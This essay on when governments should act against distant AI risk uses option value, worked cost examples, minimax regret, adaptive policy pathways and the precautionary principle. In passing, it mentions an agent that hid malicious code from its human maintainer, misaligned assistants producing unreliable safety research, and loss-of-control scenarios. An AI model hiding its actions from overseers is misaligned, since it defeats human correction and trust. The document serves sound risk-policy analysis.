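In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell argues that the right time to start work on a problem depends on when it will arrive and how long a solution will take. If astronomers found an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to work on it. The latest safe starting date is the date of the danger minus the lead time, the number of years between starting a measure and its taking effect. Work on the asteroid could start in 2054 if the lead time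 were 15 years, but should have started in 2024 if it were 45. Russell and Ng also disagreed about when the danger from AI would arrive, though that was not their main difference. Ng spoke of hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, while Russell guessed about eighty in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, as quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Russell's Human Compatible*, so the case for starting early did not rest on a near date.

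Ng did not work on the problem because he thought it was too far off for anyone to know how to. He and those who favor an early start therefore disagree about whether useful preparation can begin before the dangerous systems exist. If it can't, a long lead time is no reason to start early, because the early work would achieve nothing.

Ng's comparison of AI risk to overpopulation on Mars was easier to defend in 2015, when safety researchers had to guess what advanced AI would look like. They can now study working agents, including the one that hid its malicious code from a human maintainer. Lessons from these agents may not carry over to the AI of the 2050s, but researchers do know how to begin. Companies are also trying hard to build advanced AI, while nobody is trying to overpopulate Mars. Russell instead compares the situation to a plan to move humanity to Mars without asking what people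 will breathe there.

Some sceptics have treated distance alone as a reason to do nothing. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, surveyed AI researchers in 2016 and found that 67.5% expected superintelligence to be more than 25 years away. Etzioni called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that the researchers did not see superintelligence as a threat. Allan Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the same reasoning would dismiss climate change. They also recalled that in September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford called energy from atoms "moonshine", less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that expert doubt about a technology does not guarantee ample warning, though one hand-picked case cannot show how often experts are surprised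 in this way.

### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out when it is better to delay a decision. They had in mind natural areas that developers might destroy. Option value, in their sense, is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with a forest that a government can keep or clear for farming.

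The following figures adapt that example. Clearing the forest now is worth 200 in total. Keeping it for ever is worth 320 if its plants turn out to hold valuable genetic information and 60 if they don't, with even odds, so 190 on average. A simple comparison favours clearing. But the government could also keep the forest for now, find out what the plants are worth, and clear it later if they are worth little, for a total of 140. Waiting is then worth:

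0.5 × 320 + 0.5 × 140 = 230

Waiting is worth 30 more than clearing the forest at once, and this difference is the option value. Waiting has this value because clearing is irreversible and the government will learn something in the meantime. The OECD points out that delay gains nothing if the government will never learn what the plants are worth.

Arrow and Fisher also assumed that the information arrives with time whatever the government decides, as Hanemann (1985) explains in *Quasi-Option Value*. This is doubtful for AI, because some facts about advanced systems may be learned only when someone builds them, and others only if someone pays for the research. A government that puts off a decision and funds no research might know little more ten years later.

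It is harder to say which choice corresponds to clearing the forest. People who fear a takeover would say it is building AI that nobody may be able to control, so option value favours holding back the technology, while those who fear bad regulation would say it is the regulation. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) connects the forest argument to work by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck on firms that may do better to wait because they cannot recover their money once they have invested it. If a law closes a country's leading laboratories, their staff leave and a rival country takes the lead, repealing the law would not undo all this or bring back patients who died for lack of a treatment that AI would have found.

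A country that regulated AI too early would be poorer or weaker but could still change course, whereas no one could do so after extinction or a permanent loss of control. This difference favours caution, but only in proportion to how likely the catastrophe is and how much regulation would reduce that likelihood.

Climate economists face the same pair of irreversible losses, money they cannot recover and warming they cannot reverse. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) includes a small model in which a planner can cut emissions now or first wait for a better estimate of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Before counting any irreversible damage, the saving from waiting is:

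(α² / 4θ) × (variance of the estimate before waiting - variance after)

Here α sets how much damage a more sensitive climate does, and θ sets how fast the cost of cutting emissions rises. Waiting saves more when the planner expects to learn more. The model also includes a penalty for warming that occurs during the wait, and the planner should act at once if this penalty exceeds the saving. In studies with realistic climate figures, the penalty is typically larger than the saving.

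That finding does not transfer directly to AI. Every year of emissions adds to warming, but a year without AI regulation might do no lasting harm if dangerous systems are still decades away. The delay could do a lot of harm if firms and ministries spend that year becoming dependent on AI they cannot later remove.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma in governing new technology. While a technology is young, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology is so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge did not expect better forecasts to solve this, and advised favouring decisions that people can correct cheaply if they prove wrong.

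*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) applies a similar argument to the idea that regulators should step in once the evidence crosses some threshold. AI systems interact with one another and with society in ways that can make a harm spread exponentially, so decisive evidence may arrive only when intervention is more expensive or less effective. If the number of affected systems doubles every year, for example, a ten-year delay leaves a regulator with about a thousand times as many to deal with. In such cases, even an ordinary cost-benefit test can favour precaution. It is uncertain whether AI harms will spread this way, and the argument is much weaker for harms that grow slowly or stay in one place.

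A demand for better evidence can also be a delaying tactic. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point to the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for evidence-based policy helped to protect industry. They want governments' first regulatory aim to be finding and studying the risks. This is a sensible reply to Collingridge, since it shortens the period of ignorance without locking in the technology's design. But tobacco and fossil fuels were already doing harm that researchers could count, and an AI takeover has never occurred, so an honest sceptic has a stronger case for asking for evidence than the tobacco companies had.

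### A two-stage example

Take a catastrophe that would cost 100 and has a 10% chance of happening. If a government does nothing, the expected loss is 10. It can pay 2 now for a measure that prevents 60% of the loss, which brings the total expected cost to:

2 + 0.10 × 40 = 6

Or it can wait. Assume first that a clear warning always comes before the catastrophe and never comes otherwise. The government then pays for the measure only in the one case in ten where it is needed. If late action works as well as early action, the expected cost is:

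0.10 × (2 + 40) = 4.2

Waiting is cheaper because the government spends nothing in nine cases out of ten. But if late action prevents only 20% of the loss, waiting has an expected cost of 0.10 × (2 + 80) = 8.2, and acting now is better. The two strategies have the same expected cost when late action prevents 42% of the loss.

Warnings are not perfect, however. If the warning comes only half the time, waiting costs 7.1 even when late action works as well as early action:

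0.05 × (2 + 40) + 0.05 × 100 = 7.1

The table gives the expected cost of waiting under other assumptions, to compare with 6 for acting now.

| Share of the loss that late action prevents | Warning always comes | Warning comes three times in four | Warning comes half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.2 | 5.7 | 7.1 |
| 42% | 6.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| 20% | 8.2 | 8.7 | 9.1 |

If acting late works as well as acting early, waiting is the better choice only if the warning comes at least 69% of the time. That 69% must be the chance that the warning comes and the government acts on it, because a warning that officials ignore has the same effect as no warning.

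False alarms matter less here. If the warning also sounds in a tenth of the cases where no catastrophe is coming, the cost of waiting rises by only 0.18, because the measure is cheap. The price of the measure matters much more. If it were 5 instead of 2, acting now would cost 9, and waiting for a perfect warning would be better as long as late action prevented more than 15% of the loss. The same government could therefore be right to fund a cheap measure now and hold back an expensive one.

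Another option is to pay now for preparations that make late action work better. If spending 0.5 now raised the share of harm that late action prevents from 20% to 50%, the expected cost with a perfect warning would be 0.5 + 0.10 × (2 + 50), or 5.7, which is less than that of either acting now or simply waiting. If the warning came only half the time, the expected cost would be 8.1. Such preparation is a good substitute for early action only where people can expect to see the danger coming, which they can't if an AI conceals its aims.

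### How fast could late action work?

The example assumes how effective late action would be. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models what that effectiveness might depend on, over months rather than decades. The model starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk that people permanently lose control. The 75% figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

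A regulator in the model promises to keep the risk of catastrophe below about 1% a month and to delay development by no more than 12 months, so that a rival does not overtake. Without protection, the final AI system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the monthly limit allows, so safety research must halve the danger almost six times. If a company devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole task about 17. The company has at most 30 months to do this and develop the AI. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

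Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms, so the 57% rests on guesses. But the model shows how last-minute action could fail even with a year's delay and a willing government. By the same arithmetic, earlier research that had already halved the danger would save about three months at the end, provided it still applied to the systems of the day.

Another weakness of a late pause is that it stops only the danger from training stronger systems. The systems already in use remain dangerous, and a pause can't make up for a month in which the risk has exceeded the limit.

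### Which work should come first

Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* sets out the general trade-off. The main reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness. People can't see a distant danger clearly, so they may spend a decade on the wrong problem, on a poor approach to the right one, or on work that others would have done anyway.

There are several reasons to start early. Correcting the direction of a large effort does more good the sooner it happens. Skills and better institutions help in every later year. Ord thought that an hour spent recruiting other people might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some projects also have stages that must be done in order. Ord was least sure about this last reason, since examples from business suggest that such sequences take a couple of years rather than decades.

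Ord's rough guess was that specific technical research in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while an early effort to set direction or build up the field might have ten times the value of a later one. At the time, experts' median date for human-level AI was 2040 or 2050. Ord made an exception to the low estimate for early research that shows whether a risk is credible or helps a new field win academic respect.

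*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives a reason to do more of the technical work early. If AI arrives soon, only people working now can make it safe, whereas many others can work on AI that arrives later. Each extra year of work on a problem tends to add less than the one before, so a year of work achieves more if AI arrives soon, because fewer people will have contributed.

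Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years ahead. In the first of two models, three ratios determine the value of extra work on the early scenario relative to the later one:

(chance of early AI / chance of later AI) × (relevance of early work / relevance of later work) × (total work on later AI / total work on early AI)

Relevance here means how well people can aim their work today. Colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute estimated three ratios comparing the early scenario with the later one, and the medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable, even though that scenario was much less likely. The second model assumes that work done today attracts more work later. The median estimate was that 3 times as much past work had gone into the later problem. Multiplying the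 first ratio, 0.22, by 3 gives about 0.66, so on this model work on the later scenario was about 1.5 times as valuable.

One person guessed that later AI would receive 1.4 times as much work in total, and another guessed 30 times. Because the guesses varied so much, Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither kind of work was hugely better than the other.

The probabilities have changed since then. Ord's median is now 2038, which puts more than half the probability within the next 20 years. If early and later AI are now equally likely and nothing else has changed, the two models give 15 and 3, and both favour the early scenario. But far more people now work on AI safety, and much of their effort goes to near-term systems, which would lower both figures.

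### Preparing for more than one date

Ord's 2026 essay for Forethought applies this reasoning to a wide range of AI timelines. Ord wants governments to hedge against transformative AI arriving early, when they would be least prepared. Ord thinks it is a mistake to wait for the uncertainty to clear, because the uncertainty will probably last until transformative AI arrives, when only the bluntest responses will be left.

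But Ord also thinks that people who already take the risk seriously may be neglecting slow projects, such as founding a research field, training students or rising through a government department. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. Ord gives about a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives within that time, which lowers the book's expected value by about 20%. A slow project that is twice as good as the best quick one would still be the better choice after that loss. Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time.

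The loss depends on the forecast. Someone who gives a 60% chance of transformative AI within five years should count the same book at 40% of its full value, so a quick project half as good would be the better choice. The forecasters who shortened their timelines in November would cut the value of slow projects much more than Ord does, but not to zero, because they too leave some chance of a later date.

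The world will also have changed by the time slow projects produce results. Ord notes that by 2035 different companies might lead the field, China might have overtaken the United States in chips, and public opinion about AI might have made much stronger laws possible. Plans for a later arrival of advanced AI should therefore rely less on who is in charge today.

It may seem obvious that effort has the most effect if AI arrives soon, while few people are working on the problem. Two researchers tested this by asking how good the future would be if people avoided an AI takeover, depending on whether AI fully automates AI research in 2027, 2035 or 2045. On their scale, a takeover scores 0 and the best achievable future scores 1. Each estimated the chance of clearing four further hurdles and multiplied the results. One gave these figures:

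| AI research automated in | No extreme concentration of power | No other catastrophe | People with good enough values hold power | Society reflects well and combines its values well | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 76% | 97% | 57% | 50% | 0.21 |
| 2035 | 80% | 96% | 65% | 55% | 0.27 |
| 2045 | 75% | 95% | 55% | 40% | 0.16 |

The second researcher was much gloomier, at 0.044, 0.068 and 0.043, but also gave 2035 the highest figure. On these numbers, cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point if automation comes in 2035 does as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points if automation comes in 2027. They expected a very fast transition to make it more likely that a few people would seize power, and a late one to give authoritarian governments more influence.

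The researchers described several of the inputs as guesses they could not fully explain, and the ranking depends on political judgements that many people would dispute. Their distinction between kinds of effort is more useful. Experienced researchers and officials who can start at once may achieve the most in the early scenario, where skilled people are scarce. Money takes longer to turn into trained staff and working organisations, so funders should aim closer to 2035. A government has both experienced people and money, so a single target date would waste one of them.

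### The case for leaving it to later people

Later researchers will know more about the systems they have to control and will have AI to help them. AI could speed up safety research as it has already sped up mathematics. A company or government could then run thousands of AI researchers at once without having to find and train them. On this view, much of today's safety research is slow work that AI will soon do much faster.

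A rough test of whether to wait is to multiply the expected gain in productivity by the chance that there will still be time to use it. If an hour of research in ten years will achieve five times as much as an hour today, and there is a 50% chance that the danger will not have arrived by then, waiting multiplies the expected value of the hour by 2.5, which is a strong reason to wait if the problem is narrow and technical.

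The test treats work to prepare for early and late arrival as equally valuable, whereas Cotton-Barratt argues for giving extra weight to early arrival because later researchers will be unable to help with it. The test also assumes that people can trust what their AI assistants produce. If the systems are misaligned, their safety research may be unreliable when people need it most, and checking it will require methods developed and experts trained in advance.

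AI will speed up some tasks much more than others. It may find a proof in hours, but legislatures will still have to debate, governments will have to negotiate, and the public will have to decide whom to trust. Delaying technical work is therefore easier to justify than delaying work on institutions that take a long time to set up.

### Does an early measure last until it is needed?

A law passed now against a danger in the 2050s is useful only if it is still in force, and still fits the technology, when the danger arrives. Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023) presents a paper by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff on how long policies last. Freitas-Groff looked at more than 800 U.S. state policies that had been the subject of close referendums since 1900. A proposal that wins 51% of the vote probably differs little from one that wins 49%, except that it passed. Comparing all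 successful laws with all failed ones would be misleading, because popular proposals are more likely both to pass and to survive.

Narrowly passing, rather than narrowly failing, raised a policy's chance of being in force a hundred years after the vote by about 40 percentage points, from just under 40% to just under 80%. Many of the policies that failed had passed at a later attempt, mostly within the first few decades. The most likely explanation for the gap is that people stop paying attention once the vote is over, so the result tends to stand. Smaller samples of Congressional legislation and of referendums in other countries showed a similar pattern.

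This supports acting early, but AI policy may be less durable than the average policy decided by referendum. Policies that attracted more interest after the vote were less likely to last, and AI is likely to attract a great deal. Bills that failed in Congress also tended to pass later in a weaker form, so winning the first time made less difference there than in referendums. Rules that a president or an agency can withdraw alone may be even less durable. For example, the White House's 2023 guidance on discount rates lasted less than two years.

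A rule can also remain in force after it stops working. One that applies to AI systems above a certain amount of computing power could last a century but become useless within five years if developers learn to build dangerous systems with less.

In the two-stage example, early action cost 6, assuming the measure was certain to last. If it has only an 80% chance of being in force and effective when the danger comes, the expected cost rises to 7.2. Waiting for a perfect warning is then better if late action prevents more than 30% of the loss, down from 42%.

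Persistence also makes mistakes more harmful. If nobody pays attention to a policy after it passes, a harmful restriction on AI could last as long as a useful one. This strengthens the option-value case against passing burdensome rules too soon. Legislators could write in an expiry date, but then a rule meant for the 2050s might lapse in the 2030s, when few people remember why it was passed.

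## Choosing a policy when the probabilities are disputed

The comparison between acting now and waiting assumed a 10% chance of catastrophe, but people dispute that probability for AI. They also disagree about how AI systems acquire goals, and about whether permanent AI control would be a catastrophe if the AI treated people well. Because the models, probabilities and values are all disputed, the uncertainty is "deep" in the sense RAND used in its 2024 assessment.

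Methods for deep uncertainty start with the available policies instead of a forecast. Analysts identify the futures in which each policy would turn out badly, then look for a policy that does tolerably well in most of the futures they consider.

### Measuring regret

This example compares three policies across three possible futures, using invented losses. A government can do nothing, adopt an adaptive policy, or impose strict limits on AI development from the start. Under the adaptive policy, it pays for monitoring and preparation now and tightens the rules if signs of danger appear.

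| Policy | AI is harmless | Slow harm | Late catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Adaptive policy | 2 | 5 | 40 |
| Strict limits | 15 | 12 | 30 |

Regret is how much worse a policy turns out than the best choice for the future that actually arrives:

regret = loss under the policy - smallest loss available in that future

In a late catastrophe, for example, strict limits lose 30 and doing nothing loses 100, so the regret of doing nothing is 70.

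| Policy | AI is harmless | Slow harm | Late catastrophe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 5 | 70 | 70 |
| Adaptive policy | 2 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Strict limits | 15 | 7 | 0 | 15 |

The minimax regret rule, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. It requires no probabilities, and here it picks the adaptive policy. An analyst who gave the three futures probabilities of 95%, 4% and 1% and chose the policy with the lowest expected loss would do nothing instead. The expected loss would be 1.4 for doing nothing, 2.5 for the adaptive policy and 15.0 for strict limits.

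### Debating a threshold

The break-even probability used earlier for a $10 billion measure can also help here. Suppose only the harmless future and the late catastrophe are possible, and the catastrophe has probability p. The expected losses are then:

doing nothing: 100p

adaptive policy: 2(1 - p) + 40p

The two policies are equal when p is 2/62, or about 3.2%. Above that, the adaptive policy is better, because it wastes only 2 if AI is harmless and saves 60 if it is not. Strict limits are better than the adaptive policy only when p is above about 57%.

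Someone who puts the risk at 5% would choose the same policy as someone who puts it at 50%, because both estimates are above the 3.2% threshold, so they don't need to settle their dispute. Everyone else only has to judge whether the risk is above or below it. People can also debate the costs and savings that determine the threshold, which are easier to examine than a probability of doom. If the adaptive policy saved only 20 in a catastrophe instead of 60, the threshold would rise to 9.1%.

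Sometimes the threshold falls between the two sides' estimates, as 3.2% does between the 2022 tournament's medians of about 2% and 12%. The two sides could then try to redesign the policy. If its loss in the harmless future were 1 instead of 2, the threshold would drop to 1.6%, and the policy would be justified at either median. The losses from real policies are uncertain too, so analysts would have to give the threshold as a range.

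The adaptive policy also does better than doing nothing in the slow-harm future. If the chance of slow harm is more than about 29%, the policy is worth having even for someone who thinks a catastrophe is impossible.

### Testing a policy against many futures

Scenario planning began in military planning and spread to business. A team starts from a decision it has to make and lists the forces that could affect the result. It keeps the few that are important and highly uncertain and writes a handful of consistent stories in which they turn out differently. It then tests its options against every story and agrees on early signs that would show which one is coming true.

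Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, uses four scenarios that lie between radical abundance and human extinction. Advanced AI brings large benefits in all four, but accidents and disruption offset them to different degrees. Jackson argues that resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from such incidents, is a good hedge in every scenario. A country that develops advanced AI first could fall behind a slower rival that handles accidents better. The argument is persuasive for those four futures, but it does not extend to a takeover from which nobody could recover, because the scenarios exclude that by design.

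A handful of stories will always miss a good deal. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, set out robust decision making, which tests policies against hundreds, or even millions, of futures by computer:

1. The parties to the decision list the policies they could adopt, the uncertain factors they cannot control, the ways these might interact, and the standards by which each party would judge the result.
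2. A computer model turns the list into scenarios, each of which pairs one policy with one possible future.
3. Analysts calculate the regret of each policy in each future and choose a candidate whose regret is small in most of them.
4. The computer searches for futures in which the candidate fails.
5. The group redesigns the policy to deal with those failures and tests it again.
6. Once redesigning stops helping, analysts work out how likely the remaining failures would have to be before another policy was the better choice.

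Lempert and colleagues demonstrated this on economic growth and pollution in the twenty-first century. One early candidate policy required that pollution per unit of economic output not rise after 2010. In computer simulations, it failed badly when cutting pollution proved very expensive in poorer countries, because the target then wrecked their economies. The revised policy kept the target but let governments relax it if the cost went above 1% of output.

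The revised policy did badly in 51 of 2,278 futures. The best alternative was preferable only if each of those 51 was almost ten times as likely as each of the others, which would give them a combined chance of roughly 18%, compared with 2% if all the futures were equally likely. A panel of experts then proposed surprises that might defeat the policy, including a global epidemic and a technological breakthrough. Adding the breakthrough lowered the required ratio from almost ten to about five. The model was too crude to use for recommending real policies (it could not represent education, for example), but the exercise showed how to compare policies by judging the relative likelihood of one group of futures rather than forecasting the whole century.

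### Plans that change course

Governments can plan a sequence of measures, and the conditions for moving from one to the next, instead of choosing one policy for the next fifty years. This method, called dynamic adaptive policy pathways, grew out of Dutch water management.

Planners first define what counts as success, then identify the conditions under which the present policy will stop achieving it. A sea wall may be adequate until the sea has risen by a metre, whether that takes fifty years or a hundred and fifty, and forecasts only help to estimate the date. Planners also find the limit of each alternative measure and map the possible sequences of measures, which reveals early choices that would rule out later ones. The government then carries out the first measures, pays to keep the later ones possible, and watches for the signal to switch.

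The signal has to come early enough to leave time for the work. If a wall fails at 100 centimetres of sea-level rise and takes 30 years to replace, work must begin at 70 centimetres when the sea is rising by 1 centimetre a year, and at 40 centimetres when it is rising by 2. Severe floods would be a poor trigger, because they are so rare that the sea could keep rising for years before one occurred.

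London's flood defences are an example of this approach. In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published a plan for the Thames Estuary that runs to the end of the century. The agency checks a set of indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The first full update, described in the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, came in 2023 and moved the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. It also moved the deadline for deciding how to replace or upgrade the Barrier from 2050 to 2040, because the chosen option must be working by 2070 and planning and approval take a long time. All the options stay open until that decision is made.

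*Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) attributes the earlier upstream date to more frequent closures of the Barrier. The sea had not risen faster than the planners expected, so a government that had watched only the sea level would have kept the old deadline. The review therefore did what it was meant to do, decades ahead of time, although most of the building work still lies ahead and nobody can yet tell whether the plan will protect London from flooding.

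Haasnoot, Di Fant and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from a decade of adaptive pathways studies for climate adaptation*, examined 238 papers in depth and found that governments increasingly use adaptive pathways. The approach becomes difficult to use when many organisations with different aims share the decisions, and long-term funding remains a problem. Some of the reviewers helped invent the method and relied partly on their own experience with it, so an independent evaluation would be stronger evidence.

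AI is harder to plan for than flooding on the Thames. Sea level changes slowly, and engineers can calculate what a given rise will do to a wall. AI capabilities can jump between reviews, as METR's estimate in November suggested, and nobody knows which measurable ability would come shortly before a loss of control, so an AI plan would need much more frequent reviews and wider safety margins.

### RAND's advice on artificial general intelligence

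Sarma and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AGI, first comparing the consequences of preparing too late and too early. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments have not prepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards and regulators may be in chaos. If governments prepare in the 2020s and transformative AI does not arrive until 2050, they will have paid early for experts, testing and monitoring that remain useful.

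Sarma and colleagues also describe the drawbacks of too much precaution, so the case for preparing for early dates is less decisive than it seems. Large companies can afford to comply with rules more easily than start-ups can. Rules may also obstruct open-source developers and the use of AI for defence, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted. Taken to an extreme, the argument that being unprepared does more harm than preparing too early could justify almost any amount of spending on safety.

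They therefore sort policies by how much each depends on the date, and by what should prompt it.

| Policy | When to act |
|---|---|
| Government expertise, testing of AI systems, tracking of trends, international forums | Now, whatever the expected date |
| Support for AI research, skills and infrastructure | Continuously, whatever the expected date |
| Safety and security measures | When tests reveal a dangerous capability, even before release |
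| Help for displaced workers | When effects on jobs and wages appear, using systems built in advance |

The first row is convincing, since a government needs to understand AI in almost any future. The second is more doubtful, because supporting AI development is safe in every future only if faster progress never causes the disaster. People who want a pause think it could well do so, and they would expect large regret from this policy. Sarma and colleagues aim to preserve American leadership in AI, a reasonable goal that not everyone in the dispute shares.

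They also recommend that planners revisit their assumptions about late arrival if AI can complete software projects of several weeks without help, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. The second condition may be close to being met, judging by METR's November estimate for Anthropic, though METR estimated how much AI had sped up progress rather than the share of research that AI automates.

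Sarma and colleagues nevertheless advise against trip wires that set off a response automatically. A capability threshold is hard to define in advance, people argue about its significance once AI crosses it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can foresee. They point out that AI has already passed professional examinations and mastered tests designed to stay difficult for years, yet no single milestone has caused a dramatic change in policy.

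That history can also support firmer commitments, because officials who have promised nothing can get used to each new milestone. A middle course is to make the review automatic but leave its result open. When the event occurs, a named body would have a few weeks to recommend a response. Ministers could reject the advice if the threshold proved to be badly chosen, but they would have to publish their reasons, which would make a good threshold harder to ignore.

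### Preparing for crises without ranking them

Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and impact and prepare for those at the top. In capability-based planning, which defence ministries have used for decades, officials instead ask what the state would need to be able to do in many different crises.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, use a British example to explain the appeal of such planning. Pandemic influenza topped the national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not allow for people spreading a disease without symptoms, as happened with Covid-19. The British security risk assessment also excludes emerging risks more than two years ahead, so a distant AI danger would not enter the ranking.

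Their method starts with a library of scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, extreme concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Within each class they vary three features, such as whether someone intends the harm, and look for a scenario to fit each combination. They then list capabilities, each made up of an action and a target, such as containing an AI system that is already in use. For every scenario, raters judge whether a capability would apply, whether officials could improvise it in time, whether anything could replace it, how well it would work and what harm it might do to others. A government then picks a decision rule and uses the ratings to see which capabilities satisfy it most often. It could, for example, favour capabilities that help in many futures without backfiring, or fund only those that protect against the worst cases.

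In a pilot, the team rated 13 of 65 capabilities. Getting institutions to work together and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. If that result holds up, a government could start on both before settling how likely each crisis is. But when the team counted only capabilities that would decisively stop a crisis, getting institutions to work together qualified in just 4% of scenarios, while containing a system in use qualified in 32%. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitutes, so a government that had prepared most of them might still fail.

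These results are very tentative. The researchers supplied the ratings themselves, at most two for each judgement, and no government has tested the capabilities in a real AI crisis. The method also identifies which capabilities a government should have but not when to pay for them, so the triggers for spending have to come from elsewhere.

### The precautionary principle

Many people would answer the whole question by appealing to the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong forms. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments adopted a well-known weak version, which says that where serious or irreversible environmental damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. In the Wingspread Statement of 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners adopted a strong version, which places the burden of proof on whoever wants to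 carry out a potentially harmful activity.

The weak form is hard to reject, but it rules out only one bad argument for doing nothing, that the danger is unproven. It gives no basis for choosing between the adaptive policy and strict limits. It also covers only cost-effective measures, and to know whether a measure is cost-effective, a government needs some idea of whether the risk is above the threshold.

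The strong form does settle the choice, because it would forbid developers to build more powerful AI systems until they could show that these were safe. A related rule is to choose the policy whose worst case is least bad. In the example, the worst losses are 100, 40 and 30, so the rule favours strict limits, which have the worst loss of 30. It would favour them even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion, although they bring a loss of 15 in the harmless future.

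The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle, applied consistently, forbids every option. Strict limits on AI might let an authoritarian state take the lead, or delay a vaccine that would have stopped a pandemic, and nobody can prove that they won't. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, while the strong form puts it on developers. Under deep uncertainty neither side can meet that burden, so assigning it does little more than decide which side loses.

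The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends a narrower rule, under which people should choose the option with the least bad worst case only if they have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above what that option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. These conditions exclude the absurd cases. For AI, the first and third conditions are plausible, but the second is not, because many people care a great deal about the cures and wealth that AI could bring. The rule fits better when a government is considering one especially dangerous kind of system and people could get most of AI's benefits without it.

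### Where these methods can go wrong

Whoever chooses the scenarios can influence the answer. American officials once derived a list of emergency capabilities from 15 national planning scenarios. Twelve of the scenarios concerned terrorism, and Mengesha and colleagues note that this skewed the list.

Under minimax regret, adding an option that the rule rejects can change which of the other options it picks. If a total ban is added to the example, with losses of 60, 50 and 5, its largest regret is 60, so the rule rejects it. But the ban's low loss in a late catastrophe raises the adaptive policy's regret there from 10 to 35, and that of strict limits from 0 to 25. The rule now picks strict limits.

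Defenders of these methods recommend choosing scenarios by published criteria and letting opponents add their own. Lempert and colleagues would rather include some impossible futures than miss an important one, because the group can later remove any that affect the result but fail scrutiny. Open selection makes bias easier to spot but doesn't remove it. For example, when several scenarios fitted the same combination of features, Mengesha and colleagues kept the more severe.

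Under minimax regret, a worst case can also determine the choice of policy, however unlikely it is. If all three losses in the late catastrophe were more than one and a half times as large, the rule would select strict limits. People who think extinction is almost infinitely bad could use the rule to justify nearly any restriction that made extinction less likely. Lempert and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can be too sensitive to improbable disasters and that participants can manipulate it. They mainly use regret to find a policy's weaknesses, and will accept a policy that fails in a few futures if the group judges those futures unlikely enough.

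That reply is less reassuring when a single failure could be permanent. Thresholds handle the problem better because a worse catastrophe lowers the probability needed to justify action, but the choice still depends on that probability. If the losses in the catastrophe were ten times as large, the adaptive policy would become better than doing nothing at a probability of 0.3% instead of 3.2%, and strict limits would become better than the adaptive policy at 11.5% instead of 57%.

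The most basic criticism is that these methods still rely on probabilities but leave them unstated. Excluding a future as implausible gives it a probability close to zero, and counting the share of scenarios in which a policy works treats them all as equally likely. Mengesha and colleagues concede that the make-up of their library implicitly weights the scenarios, and that explicit weights would bring back the forecasting they wanted to avoid. The calculation by Lempert and colleagues also treats the 51 failures as equally likely, and does the same with the other futures.

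The critics are right that choosing sensibly requires some view about likelihood. A government without one would have no more reason to prepare for an AI catastrophe than for any other disaster someone could imagine. But the view can be much less exact than a forecast. In the two-future example, anyone who puts the risk between 3.2% and 57% can support the adaptive policy without settling on a number.

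## Which present measures a distant AI risk can justify

An adaptive policy consists of separate measures, and a government can adopt some and reject others. Most measures proposed against a distant AI risk would also help against nearer dangers, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. This makes the measures easier to defend, but it also makes it harder to tell how much the distant risk adds to the case for them. The figures below are invented to show the difference it can make.

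| Measure | Cost | Benefit against nearer dangers | Added benefit against a danger 30 years off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 10 | 14 | 3 |
| International inspections | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Ban on stronger AI | 100 | 30 | 20 |

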